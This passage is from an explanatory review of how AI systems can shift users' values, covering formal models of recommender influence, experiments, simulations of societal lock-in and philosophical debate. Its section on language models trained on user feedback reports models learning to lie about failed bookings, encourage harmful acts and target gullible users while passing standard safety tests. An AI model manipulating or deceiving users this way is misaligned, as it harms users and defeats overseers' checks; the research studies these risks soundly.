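| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The best policy is to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and to convert him if it is three or more. The system already has perfect information about what Bob wants at every moment, so better estimates of his values would not help. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period does something close to this calculation, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

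Original Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300, and converted Bob at 300. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every value state the person could reach. Treating Bob's values as part of the world and keeping a single reward function would not avoid the ambiguity, because we would still have to decide which Bob scores each step. The most natural choice, the Bob of that moment, gives the totals above.

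### Why freezing the initial values doesn't solve the problem

The system could instead score every step by the values Bob had at the start. If he still holds his original views when the system learns his values, it leaves him alone. But if he already believes the theories by then, its best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he stopped believing them, the system would convert him back. This is lock-in, in which a system keeps someone from changing their values because it acts on a record of their past ones.

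A therapy chatbot could do the same to someone if it learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Retraining the chatbot on his latest answers might not help, because by then he would be asking for more of the same. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper, argues that a system that keeps learning as it acts may be able to manipulate what it learns, even if it starts with several hypotheses about people's preferences and updates them on the evidence.

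An AI that keeps serving someone's initial values can also push them away from those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial values will make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes.

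Another of their examples, which they admit is less plausible, shows how this can happen with an ordinary wish. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his initial values, his score rises from −1 to a perfect 0. But he now worries about dehydration and still misses his target, and by his new values his score is −5.

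### Longer and shorter horizons

In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory has a one-off cost, and each later one brings a gain. Suppose the first costs c points, each later one earns g points, and doing nothing earns b points per step. Over H steps, conversion gives a higher total if

−c + g(H − 1) > bH, which means H > (g + c) / (g − b)

provided that g is larger than b. The table varies Bob's scores to show how much the result depends on them.

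| First conspiracy theory | Each later one | Doing nothing | Shortest horizon at which conversion wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100 | 10 | 3 steps |
| −100 | 20 | 10 | 13 steps |
| −100 | 11 | 10 | 112 steps |
| −1,000 | 11 | 10 | 1,012 steps |
| −100 | 10 | 10 | Never |

Milder payoffs delay the switch but don't prevent it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for people with two value states, when every action has a predictable result and influence cannot be undone. Each step is scored as the person would score it at the time. If the system can achieve even a slightly higher average score per step after changing the person than it can without changing them, every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because the extra score grows with every step, while the score lost in making the change stays the same. The theorem doesn't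 cover Bob, because he reverts as soon as the system stops influencing him, but the arithmetic is similar.

Short horizons can also lead to bad recommendations, even though the theorem might suggest that developers should use them. A misleading clickbait headline, for example, gets a higher score than an ordinary news story at first, but the user then loses trust in the recommendations and scores them lower. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, but one with a longer horizon can avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons with this problem in mind.

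A longer horizon therefore allows plans that take many steps, such as getting someone addicted, and gives the system time to make up for the reward it loses at first by influencing the person. But it also makes the system take delayed harm into account, if the harm eventually lowers the person's scores. In one constructed example, influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is best exactly when the number of steps is odd.

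A system can also plan further ahead than its design suggests. Suppose a video service picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then repeatedly retrains its prediction model on the results. It makes one choice at a time, but each prediction covers the whole session, including the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy a long-horizon planner would choose.

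### Eight objectives

If neither current nor initial values are a safe target, a developer needs another way to decide which values count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. In the table, R(v, t) is the score that value state v gives to step t. The person's value state is v₀ at the start, vₜ at step t and vₕ at the end, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
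|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(vₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σ R(vₕ, t) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores objections from earlier selves, so any influence that ends in approval counts as a success |
| Initial reward | Σ R(v₀, t) | A system that ignores new values should have no reason to create them | Can lock people in or push them into a life they dislike |
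| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(v, t), averaged over the values the person would probably have had at step t without the AI | People should be free to change as they would have anyway | Cannot aim for anything better than that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(vₜ, t), using only policies that leave the development of values as it would have been without the AI | This rules out influence altogether | Also rules out helpful influence, and often leaves little to do |
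| Myopic reward | R(vₜ, t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(v′, t) for one chosen value state v′ | Some values are the right ones | Someone has to choose them, and serving them can still push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | No single total: the policy must score at least as well as inaction by every value state, and no other such policy may be better for one without being worse for another | No version of the person should be worse off than without the AI | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

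The next table shows the best policy under each objective when Bob, Derek and the news reader start with their original values, those values are the privileged ones, and Bob's horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | News |
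| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

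Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three cases, and they do so by always recommending inaction, which in the third case means showing news, the default. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between being so cautious that the system may do little and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

ParetoUD allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor considers staying stuck the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But ParetoUD also recommends frightening Charlie about dehydration. In each of his value states, Charlie prefers drinking two units to one, and in none does he compare being anxious with being calm. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess. They acknowledge that a reward function in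 their model scores what happens to the person but cannot directly express a wish to keep or change one's own values, and the result reflects this limitation.

They also doubt that any formula could work in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "energised" in place of "converted". Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can do both, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the scores, which makes the question partly philosophical.

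Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Having judges compare a language model's answers after reading them is close to final reward, since an answer may have changed a judge's mind by then. These correspondences depend on idealised conditions, such as the system being able to tell which value state each person is in. Without those conditions, the pooled data combine scores from people in many value states, and training on them amounts to privileged reward for a mixture of values that nobody chose.

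### Comparing scores before and after a change

Real-time reward adds original Bob's scores to converted Bob's, as though a point meant the same to both. Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on this with a case in which both versions of a person oppose the influence:

| Value state | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

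Both versions of the person prefer inaction by five points at every step. But over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. The system gains by moving the person to a value state with higher scores, even though both versions would rather it did not.

Developers estimate those scores from ratings and choices, which don't establish how happy someone is. A person who becomes more generous with ratings would look happier without being happier, and a system could raise its total by making users easier to please. If the scores did measure happiness, one could argue that the change was good for the person. The system has an incentive to change users either way, and the dispute is about whether acting on it would be wrong.

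Another objection is that Bob's scores don't reflect how strongly he opposes becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he would hate to spend years as one, then the longer the horizon, the lower he should score the first step. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, original Bob could lower his further, and this would never end. A developer would have to judge which Bob was exaggerating.

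### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can always do nothing, and they count any departure from how values would then change as influence, even if it is accidental. They admit that doing nothing is hard to define for many real systems. A news feed, for example, has to show stories in some order, and someone without one AI assistant may use another.

The calculation that leads to Bob's conversion doesn't need this baseline, because it only compares the totals of two policies. Three of the eight objectives need it: natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. A developer who can't define the baseline can still face unwanted influence but can't use the two objectives that avoided it in all three examples.

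The choice of baseline can also reverse an objective's recommendation. In the clickbait example, the paper treats news as the default, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. ParetoUD is meant to protect every version of the reader, but if clickbait were the default, it would reject news, because a reader who still trusts the recommendations scores clickbait higher.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They propose to limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. At each step, the developer measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. One limit applies to the distance at any single step and another to the sum over all steps:

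distance at each step ≤ δ, and total of all distances ≤ B

The total counts a lasting change again at every step. A system that shifts someone by 0.1 for 100 steps uses 10 units of the budget B, twice as much as one that shifts them by 0.5 for 10 steps. The rule therefore restricts permanent effects more than temporary ones. But if a developer applied it to all users at once, opposite changes could cancel out and go undetected, because the rule compares expected preferences.

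Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, it could be the influence of a human tutor. They argue that comparing with no intervention works for preventing manipulation, but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may do harm. Their proposal makes the choices explicit but doesn't specify how to measure the distance, how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, so someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

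### A recommender that learned to move its users

The formal examples describe the best policy, but training may not find it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near the same point. As users saw more recommendations, they drifted towards preferences that would make them enjoy the content they had come to expect. Users in some parts of the circle made more predictable choices, which made it easier to get engagement from them.

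The researchers trained one system to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. They trained two more with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The table shows how much users would value the content they chose, judged by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

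| Preferences used to judge the content | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%. It did so by driving users towards one part of the circle, where they chose content that they would earlier have given a slightly negative value. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less.

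The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, to below that of even the simplest system. That is a real loss for a company that earns money from engagement. The penalised system's better results on the other two measures are less surprising, because the researchers had trained it to score well on all three.

The experiment used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. Even these pushed users' preferences in the opposite direction from the trained systems. The "natural" change in this experiment therefore depended on which items users were randomly shown.

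A real developer cannot observe users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict preference shifts from past choices. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon systems correctly but underestimated the harm. It estimated that the content chosen under the unpenalised system scored 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08. A developer could use such predictions to compare systems before release, but should be wary of treating them as proof that a system is safe.

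The experiment shows that a system can learn to influence users' preferences through ordinary training, but not that it usually will. The researchers chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and they note that not all real settings have this property. Their rule for how users' preferences change came from economic theory, and they had no data on how real users respond.

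### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran similar experiments with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more answers like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four of the situations they tested:

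| Situation | What the model learned | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | To encourage it | Reinforces an existing wish |
| A booking fails and the user can't see the error | To say that it succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip | Creates a false belief or changes a plan |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | Changes a decision |
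| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly with the user's apparent opinion | Reinforces an existing opinion |

These results are weaker evidence about values than about feedback. In the therapy and political conversations, the model got good ratings by agreeing with what users already wanted or believed. In the booking conversations, it mostly deceived them. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did and the users then rated it more highly. But the researchers call that set-up unrealistic, because it made simulated users enjoy the harmful action whenever they chose it.

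The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when gullibility was left out of the descriptions.

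Targeting of this kind would be hard to detect from averages. If a system moved 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and left the rest alone, the overall average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either, since the model scored no worse on these tests after training with 2% of such users than before.

The researchers' attempts to prevent harm had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, this stopped the model being trained from lying about failed bookings, but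 it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a problem.

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't test real users, and they chose situations in which they expected trouble. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings makes it plausible that some users reward flattery, but it doesn't show how many would reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

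All this harm appeared in conversations of one or two steps, so a language model can learn to exploit its users' feedback without planning far ahead. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, where one might expect more influence based on the theorem, and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, which suggests that their method was too weak to find the best long-horizon policies. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more effective long-horizon training would teach a language model to change its users' values.

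## Simulated societies whose norms drift

An AI system that serves someone's past values can lock that person into them. If most people used such systems, a whole society's norms might adapt more slowly. No experiment has followed a society long enough to test this, so researchers have simulated it. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, the results depend mainly on how strongly assistants pull users towards their past values and how quickly the assistants update their records of those values.

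### How the model works

The default simulation has 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, 40 for values that matter throughout society and 20 for those of the user's subculture. At any moment, one set of values would serve each group best, given its circumstances. That set would gradually change if, for example, the population aged or the economy shifted from farming to industry.

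At every step, four forces change a user's values:

change in user's values = α × (assistant's record − user's values) + w × (best values − user's values) + pull towards neighbours' average + random exploration

The assistant then updates its record:

change in record = λ × (user's values − record)

By default, α is 0.1, w is 0.05 and λ is 0.1. At each step, a user therefore moves 5% of the way toward the best values, and the assistant moves its record 10% of the way toward the user's values. The record is a running average of the user's past values, exponentially discounted with γ = 0.9.

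The paper calls α "alignment strength", but α measures influence. The idea is that people will drift back towards their former values if they rely on an assistant that consistently acts on those values.

### How far behind users fall

If the best values move steadily in one direction by 0.002 per step, the user and the record eventually move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind them. The record moves each step by λ times its distance from the user. With λ = 0.1, that distance must be 0.002 / 0.1, or 0.02.

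The user also has to move 0.002 per step, while the assistant pulls back by α × 0.02. Circumstances must supply enough pull for both:

w × user's lag = 0.002 + α × 0.02

Dividing by w gives the lag. For any speed of drift, it is

user's lag = (drift / w) × (1 + α/λ)

The term for neighbours drops out of the equations because people in the same circumstances all lag equally. The last column below shows the results of the same equations for a sudden, permanent change in the best values.

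| Assistant's pull (α) | Updating speed (λ) | Record behind user | User behind best values | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 93 |

The ratio α/λ determines how much harm the pull does. A pull as large as the updating speed doubles the lag, so even a weak pull matters if the assistant rarely updates its record.

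In this basic version, an assistant with a pull of 0.5 leaves its users 120 steps behind instead of 20, but their values still change as fast as everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a society whose institutions adapt to what people currently value, so that users who lag behind hold back the best values too. Suppose institutions close 5% of the gap at each step. Compared with the speed that outside forces alone would produce, values then change half as fast with no pull from assistants, a third as fast with a pull of 0.1 and a seventh as fast with a pull of 0.5. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

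The formulas assume steady drift, but the simulations by default use a random walk, in which the best values move in a random direction at each step. Many of those steps cancel out, so users have less to catch up with. With the same step size, the typical lag due to changing circumstances would be only about 0.006 without the pull, 0.009 with a pull of 0.1 and 0.015 with a pull of 0.5. A pull of 0.5 would therefore still more than double the lag, compared with a sixfold increase under steady drift.

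Random exploration also complicates the comparison, because the assistant's pull dampens random movements as well as useful ones. By default, exploration moves each user by about 0.008 per step, four times as far as the best values move. In simulations with a lot of exploration, users whose assistants exerted little pull did poorly.

### Shocks and faster updating

To simulate a sudden change in norms, the researchers moved the best values by 0.8 and counted the steps until users' average score returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull was stronger, and longest when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating speed was below 0.1. Faster updating greatly reduced the delay.

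In a more extreme test with a shock of 1.5, users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while the paper describes those with a pull of 0.5 as trapped. But the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. By the model's equations, the second group would still have had 37% of the gap left at that point, compared with 6% for the first, and would have closed 90% of it after 286 steps. The researchers prove that users always recover if all the settings are positive, so lock-in in this model is temporary, though it can last a long time.

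Weakening the pull automatically whenever a user fell behind helped at first, but the record stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back. Weakening the pull and also updating the record faster solved the problem. A real assistant couldn't follow this rule directly, because the rule requires knowing which values would best suit the user's circumstances.

The model also makes fast updating look easier than it is, because the assistant sees the user's values directly, without the noise in real choices. The researchers acknowledge that rapid updating could make the system unstable in practice.

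### The trust trap

In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well its record matches their current values:

share of tasks delegated = exp(−5 × distance between user and record²)

Under steady drift, that distance is 0.02 regardless of the pull, so users delegate 99.8% of their tasks whether they are 0.04 or 0.24 behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The assistant seems reliable because it agrees with the user, even when both are out of date.

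A stronger pull can make the problem harder to notice. In the test with a shock of 1.5, use would briefly fall to about 70% with a pull of 0.1, because people would adapt and notice that their assistants hadn't, but it would never fall below about 94% with a pull of 0.5. Sycophancy could also make an outdated record harder to notice. If the record trailed the user by 0.2, people would delegate 82% of their tasks, but they would delegate 98% if the assistant hid nine-tenths of the mismatch (measured by the squared distance).

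However, trust doesn't cause the lock-in in these simulations. They hold the pull constant, so an assistant influences its user just as much when she hardly uses it. How much she delegates affects only how well she does, since the assistant carries out her tasks according to its record. If the pull weakened as use declined, people who noticed an outdated record could escape its influence sooner.

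### What the model assumes

The main conclusion, that a stronger pull makes users lag further behind, follows directly from the equation for users' values. The simulations show how large the effect would be under particular settings, but neither they nor the persuasion experiments tested whether real assistants pull people towards their own past values.

There is better evidence that language models' pictures of societies are out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models' estimates of values in 40 countries with surveys conducted between about 1999 and 2023. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed position, but their estimates tended to lag behind it by several years, captured only part of the change over time, and rarely reproduced reversals. These findings support the idea of a lagging record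 but do not show that the record influences anyone.

In the model, each group also has one best set of values, and moving towards it is always an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to the past could protect people if norms changed for the worse, for example by eroding human rights. It could also help when a change is temporary. If the best values shifted for 20 steps and then returned, users without an assistant's pull would by then have moved 64% of the way towards values that no longer suited them, compared with 20% for users with a pull of 0.5. This case may be common, since most movement in adults' answers to value surveys is temporary.

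The default settings don't come from human data, and a step has no fixed length. A lag of 120 steps would be four months if a step were a day and ten years if it were a month. Everyone in the simulation has an assistant and responds to it in the same way, and nobody is born or dies. Much real change in norms comes from younger generations replacing older ones, and a young person's assistant would have no decades-old record to pull her back to.

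### Assistants that pull everyone in the same direction

Personal records preserve differences between people, but a shared influence can reduce them. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a developer whose fixed values pull on every assistant's record. In one case, the developer's values are set at zero, their pull is as strong as the user's effect on the record, and two groups' circumstances favour values of +1 and −1. If the other settings are left at their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of how people write. Diversity fell most when everyone shared one AI model that kept learning from its users, and least when each person's AI learned mainly from that person.

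Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured such a shared influence before simulating it. They asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. In the simulation, people read edited posts and form opinions by averaging what they read with their own starting opinion. If everyone gives the starting opinion the same weight, k, influence between people is balanced, and each edit moves a post a fraction e of the way towards the AI's position, then

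long-run shift in average opinion = average shift from one edit × (1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)e)

With k = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the long-run shift is 1.9 times the effect of a single edit. Raising k to 0.6 reduces it to 0.6 times. In simulations using data from a Twitter network of about 80,000 people, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the effect of one edit. The panel studies suggest that most adults tend to return to a settled position, which corresponds to a high k and less amplification. The measured bias is real, but the researchers didn't test whether reading the edited posts changed anyone's opinion.

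### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how a population could become confident in a false belief. In its model, people gather evidence about some quantity and tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report back to the AI with more confidence, and the cycle repeats.

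The population locks in a false belief if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust here is the factor by which someone multiplies another's stated certainty, so a trust of 1 means accepting that certainty unchanged. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), so certainty quadruples each time it travels from users to the AI and back. Fresh evidence adds only a constant amount per step, so it soon has almost no effect, and early errors remain.

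With millions of users, the condition looks easy to meet only if the AI adds up their certainty. If it averaged instead, its trust in each of 100 users would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge work against lock-in. Their theorem also concerns questions with a true answer, so applying it to values requires a further argument.

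The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum. In each round, they consulted an AI authority that had read everyone's opinions, then revised their own. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the convergence may reflect how language models follow instructions more than how people form opinions.

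An experiment with real people gave a less extreme result. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, had participants pass on and revise statements about whether red meat causes disease. After eight rounds, the variance of opinions was 0.45 in a network of people, 0.20 in one that was half people and half AI, and 0.36 on average in AI-only networks. In the mixed network, statements denying the link disappeared, leaving only those that affirmed it or were neutral. The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. They also asked participants what their group would agree with, not what they believed.

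Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in outside the laboratory in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on a public website. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

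Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because other changes around the time of an update could have had the same effect. Their measures track which concepts people mention, not what they think of them. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate would look alike. Someone who asks about religion one month and elections the next would add diversity without changing her values. The researchers suggest a more direct test using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

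## Arguments about which values an estimate should follow

Even a developer who knew exactly how and why each user's values had changed would still have to decide whether her system should serve the values a user has now, those he used to have, or those he would have if he knew more. Philosophers and economists were arguing about this choice long before anyone built an AI assistant. Some of them think there is little to decide, because they doubt that people's basic values change much.

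### The case for a fixed target

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. They try to explain changes in people's behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and skills, rather than concluding that tastes have changed.

One of their examples is someone who listens to more good music the more she has already heard. On their account, she wants music appreciation, which she produces from listening time and skill, and listening adds to her skill. If a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour and a practised listener gets two, the practised listener needs half as much time for the same appreciation. She may therefore choose more of it without caring more about music than before, just as she might buy more bread at half the price.

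Heroin use can grow for the opposite reason. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose ten doses a month produce ten units of euphoria at first, and each dose later produces only half a unit. A user who settles for eight units will then need sixteen doses. The user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though their tastes have stayed the same.

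If Stigler and Becker are right that tastes stay constant, an AI system should keep its estimate of people's tastes fixed and update only its estimate of their skills and circumstances. Models of people who are still learning what they like already work this way. But Stigler and Becker acknowledge that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. An analyst who is free to assume hidden skills and costs can explain almost any behaviour with constant tastes, and one who lets goals change freely can explain the same behaviour with changing goals. Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence beyond the choices themselves.

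A second argument for a fixed target is that some changes bring people closer to what they would want if they were better informed. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research on students whose preferences about education changed when the researchers corrected the mistaken beliefs behind them. An AI system could aim at the informed preference from the start. Some philosophers go further and hold that everyone's values are estimates of what is objectively valuable, so that a better-informed estimate should replace a worse one.

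In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) considers that view implausible but accepts the argument from constant tastes in simple cases. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays wants a pleasant taste all week, so on Monday she should order chocolate for Friday.

Pettigrew's harder case is Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and police work would probably make her value conformity much more. It is hard to name anything specific that she would want throughout. The natural answer, that she always wants to get whatever she prefers at the time, implies that she should take any job that gives her more of what she will come to want, however much the job changes her. Real-time reward, one of the eight formal objectives for AI systems,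 has the same flaw. A target this general is fixed, but it gives a system no reason to avoid changing people's values.

### Preferences that people form by choosing

The case for a fixed target also assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks about it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences when asked. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, more people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were the same. The option people appear to prefer can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or price the options.

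Choosing can change preferences too. People tend to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A judge who compares two almost equally good AI answers might come to prefer the one she picked because she picked it. If she made the same choice a week later, she would seem to have had a settled preference all along.

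This is a serious problem for a system that tries to learn a fixed ranking of options, but a smaller one for a system that tries to learn values. Tan and colleagues describe preferences as something people construct from their reasons and values. Someone's values could stay the same while she forms new preferences from them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) challenges the idea that values stay the same. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what someone values, and becoming a parent is the standard example. According to Pettigrew, one of the book's central claims is that people without children can't imagine being the parents they might become well enough to judge how much they would value that life.

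If Paul is right, "what she would want if better informed" may have two answers. The parent knows what raising a child is like, but she learned it through an experience that also changed her values. An AI system would then have no neutral, fully informed version of her to consult. It is uncertain how often this happens, because surveys that follow individuals give mixed evidence on whether life events change people's values.

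### Present values, past values or both

Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asked for a burger. She resembles a character in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), whose case Beck (1989) quotes in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to revoke it.

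Parfit thinks she is right to refuse. In his view, such things as shared memories and aims connect the stages of a life to varying degrees. When the connection is weak enough, we can speak of a different, later self. The older man then can't release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one, just as nobody can release her from a promise to someone who has died.

Beck objects that Parfit applies his principle selectively. If a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man had no right to give away his later self's inheritance. Twenty years have probably changed the wife as well, so the promise may no longer bind her. The husband has lost his ideals but kept some of his memories, character traits and projects, so he may still have some right to release her from the promise. An assistant that stores Alice's instruction avoids the objection about the wife, because the stored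 text doesn't change, but the other two still apply.

At the other extreme, the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. As a young man, for example, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. After he lost the desire, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

Pettigrew argues that past values can matter, especially when a past self made sacrifices. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to become a physicist. She has a university place only because her past selves gave up time with friends to study. Pettigrew thinks she may give their wishes some weight, just as a woman might respect the wishes of her dead grandmother, who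 had set aside her own interests to teach her.

But honouring past values is easily confused with recognising that someone hasn't changed. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin used such cases to argue that past values count. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda, by contrast, finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* when she believes she has many years left. She is fatally injured on the way home and also asks for a priest. She has changed, so her request reflects her values. An observer who saw only the two requests would have to distinguish moral change from noise, as the kidney researchers did.

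### A weighted sum

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their values:

value of an outcome = sum of (weight of each self × value that self gives the outcome)

The weights add up to 1. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri currently gives life as a police officer a value of 3 and life as a conservation officer a value of 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value that life at 10. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values won't change. The table leaves out her past selves.

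| Weight on present self | Weight on future self | Police officer | Conservation officer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 60% | 40% | 5.8 | 5 | Police |
| 71% (5/7) | 29% (2/7) | 5 | 5 | Either |
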